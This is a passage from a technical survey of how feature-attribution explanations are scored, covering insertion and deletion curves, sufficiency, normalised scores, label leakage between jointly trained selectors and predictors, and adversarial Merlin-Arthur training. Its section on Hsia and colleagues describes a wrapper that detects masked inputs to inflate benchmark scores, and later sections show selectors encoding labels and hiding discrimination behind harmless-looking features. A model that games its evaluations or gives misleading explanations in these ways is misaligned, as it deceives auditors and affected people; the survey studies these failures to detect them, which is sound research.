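Insertion and deletion scores can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four attribution methods on two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and wrote that the scores were better for ResNet50, as one would expect of the more accurate network. That is true of insertion, where their own method scored 0.727 on ResNet50 and 0.666 on VGG16. But VGG16 did better on deletion, where lower scores are better, with 0.098 against 0.108 for ResNet50. The other three methods show the same pattern. This is likely because a more confident network assigns a higher probability at every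 step, which raises both scores.

### Formulas that count the visible part

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, combine size and probability in one score:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

In this formula, a is the visible share of the picture, p is the probability the classifier assigns to the class given only that part, and the logarithm is natural. Lower scores are better. The floor of 0.05 keeps the score stable when the area is tiny and makes log(0.05), about −3.00, the best possible score. The score has no upper limit, because −log(p) keeps growing as p approaches 0.

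If we read a as the share of words, mask A scores log(0.2) − log(0.72) = −1.28 and mask B scores log(0.5) − log(0.88) = −0.57, so A is better because its score is lower. Above the floor, the formula ranks masks by the ratio a/p, so halving the visible share makes up for halving the probability. B shows 2.5 times as many words as A, but its probability is only 1.2 times as high.

That trade-off can favor short inputs too much. A single word with p = 0.40 would score −1.39, better than A, although the classifier would no longer call the review positive. Showing no words would score even better, at log(0.05) − log(0.50) = −2.30. This happens because there are only two classes, so a blank input already gets a probability of 0.50. With a thousand classes and a blank probability of 0.001, showing no words would score +3.91.

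Dabkowski and Gal designed the score for that second situation, and they don't actually test a masked picture. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole visible part, stretch it to the size the classifier expects, and classify that. This prevents a mask from drawing misleading patterns, but two useful pixels in opposite corners count as the entire picture. On ImageNet photographs the average scores for one network were:

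| Part of the picture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1.366 |
| Central box, half the area | 0.645 |
| Box from a standard gradient map | 0.451 |
| Box from their trained masks | 0.318 |
| Box drawn by people around the object | 0.284 |

The central box is the same for every photograph, yet it achieves about two-thirds of the trained masks' improvement over the whole picture. Its smaller area accounts for 0.69 of its 0.72 gain. The scores also depend on the classifier, because a network that gives the right class a low probability scores badly however good the mask is.

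Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, correct for the probability of the blank input. Their simple confidence gain is the share of the classifier's rise in confidence that the visible part achieves alone:

simple gain = (p(visible) − p(blank)) / (p(full) − p(blank))

The concise confidence gain divides this by the visible share of the input:

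concise gain = simple gain · (all features / visible features)

Higher scores are better for both. Mask A has a simple gain of 0.22/0.40 = 0.55 and a concise gain of 0.55 · 10/2 = 2.75. Mask B has a simple gain of 0.95 and a concise gain of 1.90. Selvaraj and colleagues compare the concise gain to a density of information. By that reading, mask A's words carry, on average, 2.75 times as much information as the average word in the review.

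Unlike Dabkowski and Gal, they require the classifier to predict the correct class from the visible part. If it doesn't, they enlarge the mask at its edges until it does, and score the enlarged mask. They say the simple gain ranges from 0 to 1 and the concise gain from 0 to the number of pixels. These ranges hold only if the visible part's probability lies between those of the blank and the full input. The five words outside B, for example, have a simple gain of −0.75, which is below the range.

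| Score | Good direction | Mask A | Mask B | Better mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | low | 0.18 | 0.02 | B |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Dabkowski and Gal | low | −1.28 | −0.57 | A |
| Concise confidence gain | high | 2.75 | 1.90 | A |
| Fraction hidden | high | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |

A uses three fewer words than B, but its probability is 0.16 lower. Sufficiency measures only the difference in probability, and the fraction hidden measures only the difference in words. The two scores between them weigh one difference against the other, as the index F·I does for a whole collection of inputs. That weighting can depend on the fill. If the blank review had a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.50, the concise gain would be 1.40 for A and 1.84 for B, so B would rank higher. The ranking switches when the blank review's probability is about 0.61.

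Mask A shows what was enough for a positive label in fewer words than mask B. But B is more useful for seeing what the decision depended on, because hiding its words reverses the label, whereas hiding A's words leaves p at 0.60 and the review is still classified as positive.

### Disagreement between masks of the same size

Fixing the number of visible features removes only part of the disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model of four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the input they explain. They compare three attribution maps by their two top-ranked features, with hidden features set to 0. They also include a third score, infidelity, which is low when a map's numbers match the real effects. In this example it is the average squared difference between each feature's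 score and the drop in output when that feature alone is hidden. Rescaled so that the full output is 1, their figures are:

| Top two features | Output, those two only | Output, the other two only | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Infidelity (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.070 |

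Each map is the best of the three on one score. Hiding feature 1 alone lowers the output by 0.60, far more than hiding any other feature, so a map that matches the actual effects of hiding single features must rank it first. But features 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the output without the others. The model is monotone, so the reversals don't depend on features that work against each other.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of score must be justified by the purpose of the explanation and is not a neutral decision about measurement. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a procedure, proposed by a US bank, that compares notices of a fixed length, so a score that rewards short explanations would add nothing. They find that the setting supports some of the procedure's other choices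 but leaves others unresolved.

### Tests on real pictures

A constructed example proves that scores can disagree, but not that they do in practice. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and one network that was right 86% of the time. They graded four attribution methods and, as a control, an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network.

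One of their scores was the average drop in class probability as they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with the most relevant. This is close to averaged comprehensiveness, and a larger drop is better. They also measured the drop starting with the least relevant pixels, which leaves the top-ranked ones visible, as sufficiency does. In this case a smaller drop is better. A third score was the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the drop when they changed only that pixel. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

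The two orders gave opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input and SHAP did best. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third, and gradient × input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low relevance to large patches of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. A good score in this test can therefore reflect properties of the images more than how the network works.

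They also checked whether each score ranked the methods consistently from picture to picture, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every picture and about 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Across all scores and fills, alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. With 10,000 pictures, a method's average score is still very precise, but the method with the best average may give one of the worse maps for a particular picture.

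Correlations between the scores were mostly weak and varied by method. Across pictures, the correlation between the two deletion orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A high score is good in one order and bad in the other, so a positive correlation between the raw scores means that pictures with a good result in one order tend to have a bad result in the other. Perhaps the classifier's probability falls for some pictures whichever pixels change.

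Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one network on one task, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often. They recommend that other researchers run the same checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of these checks to grade image metrics. Many researchers still rely on the familiar scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* chose sufficiency and comprehensiveness partly because the literature regards them as reliable. Sarpong and Commey include both in their 2026 survey, but note that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent.

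### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that a developer can raise the ERASER scores while every explanation stays the same. The trick depends on the fact that masked texts look different from normal ones. They trained a second network to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the explanation for some label, or contains only the words left over. A wrapper program then acts on the result:

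1. If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations don't change.
2. If the text contains only the explanation for a label, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 1.
3. If the text contains only the leftover words, the wrapper gives the label a probability of 0.

For the ten-word review, a perfect wrapper would give both masks A and B a sufficiency score of 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.90 − 0 = 0.90. These are the best possible values.

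Hsia and colleagues tried the wrapper on film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the explanation. The table uses ERASER's direction for sufficiency, in which low is good:

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, before | After | Sufficiency, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
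| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's score on complete reviews was 92.4 throughout. Comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on average, and sufficiency improved by only 0.05, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident when it received only the explanation. With the wrapper, random words had a far higher comprehensiveness than LIME had without it. (The paper prints the same figures for random words in another collection, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The other three methods show the same effect.)

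The same trick works on the fraction hidden. If the wrapper recognises a random tenth of the words as an explanation and returns the original label, that tenth passes the simplest test of sufficiency and the fraction hidden is 0.90, regardless of how much of the input the original classifier needed.

Few developers would build such a wrapper in good faith, and an auditor who could read the code would find it. But ordinary training might move a classifier in the same direction without any intent to deceive. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* puts insertion and deletion scores into the training objective. The resulting classifier may really be easier to explain, or it may have learned to respond to masked pictures in ways that improve its scores, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two. Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark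 should withstand this kind of optimization, since its purpose is to encourage people to improve their results. Retraining the classifier on masked inputs would defeat the wrapper, but the test would then apply to a different classifier.

### Scaling the scores to each model

A repair exists for another weakness, which is that the best achievable score differs between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate it with two weighted sums of four features, all equal to 1:

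f1 = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4

f2 = 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

Each model's weights explain it perfectly. Hiding f1's features from the largest weight down gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its average comprehensiveness is 0.75. For f2 the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the average is 0.90. Hiding the smallest weights first gives the sufficiency scores, where lower is better, of 0.50 for f1 and 0.35 for f2. f2 does better on both measures because it relies mostly on one feature, not because its explanation is more accurate.

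Edin and colleagues therefore find the highest and lowest averages that any ranking could achieve for a given model and input, and rescale:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest value in the numerator, but its displayed formula subtracts the highest, which would make every score zero or negative. Both perfect explanations now have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

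The correction can be large. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible average score was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. If the lowest possible average were 0 for both, a raw score of 0.25 would become 0.83 for the first model and 0.31 for the second. Edin and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to compare rankings before and after rescaling across twelve language models and five collections of longer texts. The correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of explanation methods within a model, but for rankings of models it fell as low as 0.25 on comprehensiveness and 0.43 on sufficiency. They found eleven published studies that had compared models on the raw scores.

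Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the features, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, a beam search estimates the limits, which took about ten minutes for a text of 512 word pieces on a fast graphics processor. On news articles, the limits settled only with a beam of 1,000 instead of the usual 5, so a smaller beam could have given the wrong correction.

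Normalising is a drawback for someone who wants to grade the classifier, because it deliberately removes f2's advantage. The classifier f2 got better raw scores because it needs less of its input, which is what the fraction hidden is supposed to reward. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable in a model, but they want researchers to measure it separately, with the entropy of the attribution scores, so that it doesn't affect the grade of the explanation.

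## When the choice of mask reveals the label

All the scores so far treat the visible values as the evidence for the classifier's answer. But when a selector and a predictor learn together, the selector reads the whole input before it chooses a mask, so the pattern of visible and hidden positions can encode the label, whatever the visible values are. Researchers call this label leakage. It can produce a high fraction hidden and high fidelity even when the visible values contain no evidence for the label.

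Suppose a bank trains a selector and a predictor on the loan table from the first section. The selector learns to show only income for applicants who should be approved and only age for those who should be refused. The predictor can then ignore the numbers and simply approve if the income column is visible and refuse if the age column is. Four of the five columns are hidden, so the fraction hidden is 0.8, and the predictor is as accurate as the selector. A refused applicant who asked why would be told "age", which had nothing to do with the decision.

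### One pixel for any digit

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the training objectives of two popular methods, L2X and INVASE, reward this kind of code. In L2X, the researcher fixes the number of visible features, k, in advance. The selector learns which k features to show for each input, and the network multiplies the input by the mask, which sets the hidden features to zero. In INVASE, the selector gives each feature a probability of being visible, and the objective penalizes each visible feature, so the number of visible features can vary between inputs. Both methods train the predictor on inputs masked by the selector, and adjust the selector according to how well the predictor does.

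The argument applies when the full input determines the label and there are no more classes than features. The selector can then compute the label itself, assign a different feature to each class, and show only the feature for the correct class. The predictor learns which feature stands for which class, so it makes no errors. Showing more features would increase the penalty without reducing the error, so the best solution under the objective never shows more than one. The empty mask can even represent one of the classes.

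If the label is uncertain, the selector can encode class probabilities in the same way. A 784-pixel image has 307,721 possible masks that show at most two pixels, and each mask could stand for a different list of probabilities.

With ten digits and 784 pixels, MNIST easily meets the condition on the number of classes. A network could hide 783 of the 784 pixels (99.87%) and show nothing that a person could recognise as evidence for the digit. Jethani and colleagues found that L2X does almost this. With one visible pixel per picture, its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received full pictures. Those figures give a fidelity F of 0.98 and an index F·I of 0.98, slightly above Hide-and-Seek's index of 0.97 on MNIST.

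### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier called EVAL-X. During training, a coin toss decides whether each feature is visible, so EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from the mask. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability of each label given the visible values. They then run EVAL-X on the masks that the selector chose. If its accuracy is much lower than the original predictor's, that predictor was probably using the positions of the visible features.

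An evaluator trained on the selector's own masks, as in the ROAR test, would not reveal the problem. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that such an evaluator can learn the code and give a high score to the method that produced it.

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, applies the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, while its selector learns to choose small masks from which that predictor can recover the label. Encoding the label in the choice of mask would not help the selector, because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices. BASE-X, a control version, uses the same techniques but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

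For the MNIST comparison, they gave each method the setting with the fewest visible pixels that kept accuracy within 5% of the network on full pictures:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same masks |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The result for L2X is no better than an evaluator would get by always answering "1", since 1,135 of the 10,000 test pictures are ones. BASE-X represented some digits, such as 1 and 7, by showing a few pixels or none. BASE-X and REAL-X differ mainly in whether the networks train jointly, so the gap between 56.9% and 86.7% is good evidence that joint training causes much of the problem.

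EVAL-X may exaggerate that problem when masks are very small. During training, its coin tosses leave about 392 of 784 pixels visible, so it almost never receives an image with only one. Some of its errors on L2X's masks could therefore come from too little training on such inputs. Ellinson and colleagues suspect a similar weakness in REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from half-visible inputs. For small tables, Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X directly by training 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate models, but the trend across methods was the same.

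They also tested the four methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, in which a network had to recognise an enlarged heart. About half showed one, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor and 54.0% accurate with EVAL-X. For BASE-X the figures were 74.3% and 51.7%.

Two radiologists then looked at the masks for 50 of the X-rays, with the four methods in random order. They judged whether each visible part was enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 4, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X tended to show the edges of the heart, which doctors use for this diagnosis. Two radiologists is a small sample, and their rankings measure whether the visible part makes sense to doctors more than whether the network used it. However, REAL-X also did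 best under EVAL-X.

Neither Jethani and colleagues nor Ellinson and colleagues tested the 2020 Hide-and-Seek network for leakage. Like L2X, it trains its two networks jointly and replaces hidden pixels with zeros, so the hider could in principle pass the label to the seeker through its choice of pixels. On MNIST, this would be slightly harder if black pixels have the value zero, because a visible black pixel would look the same as a hidden one. The hider would have to use pixels with ink, perhaps showing ink near the top for one digit and near the bottom for another. That is only a weak obstacle, since 12 visible pixels can form about 10²⁶ patterns and the code needs only ten. The high scores from 2020 may still reflect real evidence in the visible pixels, and running EVAL-X on the hider's masks would help determine whether they do.

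### Switch features

Leakage can also hide one important feature while the rest of the mask looks sensible. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to their risk. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pass the predictor the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the selector can leave out the blood test and use one fewer feature. A doctor who reads the explanation would not learn that the blood test mattered.

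Ellinson and colleagues call such a feature a switch, and show that a selector can hide it without changing anything else in the mask. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Suppose the selector shows the temperature on cold days and replaces it with a fixed value on warm ones. The predictor can learn that the fixed value means "warm". No useful information is lost, because all that matters about the temperature is whether it is below 20 °C, and the selector shows one feature fewer on every warm day.

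They prove that the usual training objective gives this solution a better score than the correct one. The selector can hide the switch on a share of inputs at least equal to the probability of the more common side. In their tests with eleven random numbers, the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a code of this kind would hide it half the time. INVASE marked it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. The proof shows only that the code is available, so training may not produce it, or may produce another that hides the switch even more often. In similar tests by Jethani and colleagues, INVASE showed the switch in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%, depending on the rule that produced the labels.

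In tests by Ellinson and colleagues, INVASE found 83% to 90% of the important features, and more than 99% when they added the switch to every mask by hand. Nearly all its misses therefore came from hiding the switch. But this error improves the fraction hidden, because a mask without the switch hides one more feature.

REAL-X found the switch every time in these tests, because its predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector hides. The drawback is that the predictor must handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. In one of the tests with a switch, 15% of the features REAL-X chose were irrelevant, compared with 4% for INVASE.

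### Filling the gaps with random draws

Ellinson and colleagues keep the two networks together but make this code hard to use by filling in hidden values with random draws. On a warm day, the predictor might receive 12 °C or 27 °C in place of the hidden temperature, and it cannot easily distinguish the replacement from a real value. Hiding the switch now lowers accuracy, so training favors showing it. Across 20 runs of each test, the method found the switch at a median rate of 100%.

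Their guarantee against leakage also assumes that masks contain only zeros and ones, and that the replacements come from the conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. The masked input would then look like an ordinary one. In practice, they draw each column separately, from its marginal distribution. In a table of credit-card bills, this could put a bill of $9,000 in March between visible bills of $200 in February and April. A predictor that has learned how bills usually relate could use the odd value to detect that the selector hid March.

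Exploiting such clues is harder than recognising a zero, and the experiments suggest that the network did not do so. Ellinson and colleagues gave all eleven features correlations from 0 to 0.9 with one another, and their method still found the switch at least 99.4% of the time. They also tried knockoffs, which are artificial data meant to preserve the relations between columns. These did not improve the results, and in one of six tests the network found only 89% of the important features, compared with 98% when each column was drawn separately.

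Filling in hidden features with exact conditional draws does not rule out leakage when the selector's choice can depend on the features it hides. Let x1 and x2 be two independent fair coin tosses, and let the label be x2, so that x1 contains no information about the label. Suppose the selector shows only x1 if it equals x2 and hides both tosses otherwise, and new coin tosses replace the hidden values. In half of all cases, the first value in the masked input is the real x1, which equals the label. In the other half, it is random and equals the label half of the time. A predictor that repeats the first value is therefore right 75% of the time, although x2 is never visible.

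The masked inputs in this example have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so no value looks out of place. The proof by Ellinson and colleagues doesn't cover this example because it assumes a fixed set of visible features, while this selector chooses the set based on the input. They note that the same dependence breaks the theory behind knockoffs, but it affects conditional draws too. The trick gives 75%, the same as showing x2 half of the time without the trick, so training might never find it. Still, it is too strong to say that random draws make the trick impossible.

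### A definition of encoding

These examples have a common structure, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn into a definition. Let S be the set of features that the selector shows and x_S their values. The selector is encoding if, for some masks that it really produces,

p(y | x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ p(y | x_S)

The right-hand side is the probability of the label y given the visible values alone. The left-hand side also takes into account that the selector chose to show those features and no others. In the coin example, seeing x1 = 1 leaves the label at 50:50, but if we also know that the selector chose to show x1, we can be certain the label is 1.

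The definition also covers a subtler case, where the visible part looks like good evidence. Suppose a review says, "My day was terrible, and the film was not great." A selector could read the whole review, classify the opinion of the film as negative, and show only the word "terrible". The explanation seems convincing because that word usually goes with bad reviews, but here it describes the day. A selector that encodes can therefore mislead readers about which words the answer came from, even without using strange positions or punctuation.

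A selector that always shows the same features cannot encode, since its choice never changes. If a selector does not encode, everything the explanation reveals about the label is in the visible values. Readers can then judge the explanation by those values alone, although the values may still predict the label poorly.

Puli and colleagues then use an input of three fair coin tosses, a, b and c, to ask whether existing tests can detect encoding. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The table gives the scores of a perfect EVAL-X for four ways of choosing the visible part of the input. The last score is the average natural logarithm of the probability EVAL-X assigns to the true label, and values closer to zero are better.

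| Visible part | Fraction hidden | Encoding? | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 0.67 | no | 50% | −0.69 |
| Always a | 0.67 | no | 70% | −0.61 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.67 | yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| c, with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | 0.33 | no | 90% | −0.33 |

When a perfect EVAL-X receives only a = 1, it gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. That average includes cases where the label does not depend on a, but this selector shows a only when the label does. Predicting 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, because the selector used c to decide what to show. EVAL-X does not use the information in the choice of mask, but it still rewards the selector that hides c.

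Without a limit on the number of visible features, the fourth choice gets the best log-probability. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that a selector with the best possible log-probability is never encoding. But if the researcher allows only one visible feature, the encoding selector gets a better log-probability than both non-encoding ones. A preference for small masks therefore weakens EVAL-X's protection.

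Hsia and colleagues, who showed how to raise the ERASER scores, also report two simple schemes that encode the label and still get optimal scores on EVAL-X. This need not contradict the proof by Puli and colleagues, because the proof concerns log-probability, while Jethani and colleagues use accuracy and a related measure of ranking. As the table shows, a selector that encodes the label can have the same accuracy as the best one that doesn't.

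Puli and colleagues therefore measure encoding directly. They calculate how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond what the visible values already reveal. They use mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero when two things are unrelated. In the coin example, this added information is about 0.10 for the encoding selector and 0 for the other three. They build a score called STRIPE-X on this measure and prove that it ranks every non-encoding selector above every encoding one. They used the score to find encoding in explanations that language models had produced for film-review labels.

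### Masks that support the wrong label

A classifier that never trained with a selector cannot have learned a shared code with it, but a well-chosen mask can still produce an output that has little to do with the classifier's decision on the full input. When hidden features are replaced by their averages, the loan classifier approves the applicant from the first section if it receives only the late payments, but refuses if it receives only the years in the job. If a mask counts as proof of a decision, the bank can prove either approval or refusal by choosing which feature to show.

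Gupta and colleagues found the same thing in image networks. For one photograph, a network gave "ship" a probability of at least 0.99 and "cat" at most 0.00001. They searched for a mask that would favour "cat", then started from a grey image and revealed the photograph in the order given by that mask. The area under the insertion curve for "cat" was 0.18. For a photograph of a bird, a mask that favoured "frog" had an area of 0.71, although the network had given "bird" a probability that was also at least 0.99. Their search already included a term that keeps masks smooth, so smoothness alone does not prevent this.

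They borrow two terms from logic to describe what a good method should do. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. An ordinary test of sufficiency checks only completeness, since it asks whether the mask supports the label that the classifier chose. To check soundness as well, a researcher has to produce a mask for every label, including the wrong ones. Let p be the label's probability on the full picture and A the area under its insertion curve. Then

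completeness = A / p, or 1 if that is larger than 1

soundness = p / A, or 1 if that is larger than 1

Completeness is low if the mask supports the label much less than the full picture does, and soundness is low if the mask supports the label much more. In practice, minimum values stop labels with tiny probabilities from dominating the scores. The overall score for a picture is the worst score over all labels.

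Their worked example is a photograph to which the network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. They compare two versions of their own method with an earlier one by Phang and colleagues, and consider only these two labels:

| Method | Area, "desk" | Area, "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theirs, strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
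| Theirs, weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

The usual insertion test would rank the second method highest because it has the largest area for the top label. But that method can also inflate the probability of "desktop computer" to more than twice the network's own estimate. The first method supports "desk" almost as well and exaggerates "desktop computer" far less.

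The pattern was similar on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes. The default method, which searches for coarse masks and then enlarges them, had an average completeness of 0.84 and a soundness of 0.84. Searching for fine-grained masks instead raised completeness to 0.86 but lowered soundness to 0.58. Researchers had usually justified coarse, smooth masks by saying that they look natural to people. These results give a reason that does not depend on human taste, since such masks are less able to support a label that the network rejects.

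Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A random map scored 0.69, higher than Fong and Vedaldi's method at 0.60, because a method that finds little evidence for any label will rarely exaggerate the evidence for one. Phang and colleagues' method matched the best soundness, 0.84, by returning the mask for the top label whichever label the researcher asked about. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, its soundness also rose considerably. Their score tests only the masks a given method produces, so misleading masks may exist even when the score is high.

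### An adversary that chooses misleading masks

A second selector can be trained to look for misleading masks. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds this into the classifier. The names come from a type of proof in complexity theory. Arthur is the predictor. Merlin, a cooperative selector, chooses a visible part of the input that helps Arthur find the right class. Morgana, an adversarial selector, looks for a visible part of the same input that leads Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur is not told which selector chose the mask, and may answer "don't know".

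Consider a set of pictures of boats and islands in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can use a code. Merlin shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur learns to answer accordingly. With Morgana in training, the code stops working:

1. Morgana shows Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
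2. To avoid this error, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to sea or sky.
3. Merlin's patches of sea and sky no longer help, so Merlin has to show something that only one class contains, such as the boat itself.

Wäldchen and colleagues credit Chang and colleagues with the idea of adding an adversary, and contribute a guarantee based on two numbers that a researcher can measure on test data. Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the right class when Merlin chooses the visible part. Soundness is the probability that Arthur does not give the wrong class when Morgana chooses the visible part. Both numbers describe how trained networks behave, whereas Gupta and colleagues calculate scores with the same names for masks of a fixed classifier.

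The guarantee concerns precision. Take a picture, note the visible part that Merlin chose, and find all the pictures in the data that contain the same part. Precision is the share of them that belong to the same class, averaged over pictures. A patch of sky that is equally common in both classes has a precision of 0.5. Since precision ignores who chose the patch, a code cannot raise it. For two equally common classes, the guarantee is

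precision ≥ 1 − e_c − r·e_s / (1 − e_c + r·e_s)

where e_c is the error rate with Merlin, e_s is the rate at which Morgana misleads Arthur, each for the worse of the two classes, and r = κ/α. The quantity α compares Morgana's success at finding such parts with Merlin's. If Morgana finds them only half as often, α is 0.5. The quantity κ describes an awkward property that some data have. Suppose that both error rates are 5%:

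| r | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.11 |

The visible parts must be informative at r = 1, but the guarantee is useless at r = 100, because even a part with no information has a precision of 0.5.

An invented set of 14 pictures shows how κ can become large. In the first class, six pictures each contain a different fish and one picture contains six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures each contain one of those fruits and one picture contains all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class. But Merlin and Arthur can agree that a fish means the first class and a fruit means the second. This rule fails only for the two pictures with six objects, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or 86%, while the precision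 is only 0.5. Here κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of only 0.36.

The guarantee therefore assumes that κ is small and that Morgana is about as capable as Merlin. Researchers can make the second assumption plausible by giving both selectors the same kind of program, but there is currently no way to confirm the first for a complex dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the largest number of possible visible parts in one input, but if any group of pixels may be a visible part, that number is far too large for the bound to be useful. They conjecture that even when κ is large, Merlin would have difficulty finding the patterns needed to exploit it. The theory also covers only two classes and assumes that each input has a single correct label.

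The first experiment tested whether a classifier can hide discrimination. The networks were trained on US census records to accept only men, and Merlin could show one column, with a penalty later added for showing "sex". When training ignored soundness, Merlin responded to the penalty by using a code, showing education for men and working hours for women, so the discrimination continued even though both columns looked harmless. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed "sex" despite the same penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about the level of guessing, so the discrimination stopped.

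This test excluded the columns for marital status and family relationship, which are closely tied to sex. If they were included, Merlin could show them instead, and soundness would not prevent this because their values do carry the information. An auditor would still have to decide whether basing a decision on them amounts to discrimination. The auditor would also need a Morgana at least as powerful as the audited company's Merlin, since a weaker one would miss codes that Merlin can use.

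On MNIST, they trained networks to separate 2 from 4 and 6 from 9, and compared the guarantee with the actual precision. They measured precision by searching the collection for other pictures with the same pixels that Merlin had shown. For one 4, they found 13 such pictures, all fours. The guarantee, calculated as if κ and α were moderate, was never higher than the measured precision, which supports the assumptions for these simple pictures. It was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but fell sharply for very small masks, which would score highest on the fraction hidden. They suggest this is partly because Arthur tends to give up on one of the two classes when little is visible, which lowers completeness for that class.

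## Classifiers tested on masked inputs unlike their training data

Most classifiers are not trained on masked inputs. Masked-input shift is the difference between masked inputs and the classifier's training inputs. It makes either result of a sufficiency test ambiguous. The answer may change because the mask hid the evidence, or because the classifier is reacting to unfamiliar values that replaced the hidden part. The answer may stay the same because the visible part was enough, or because the replacement values produced it.

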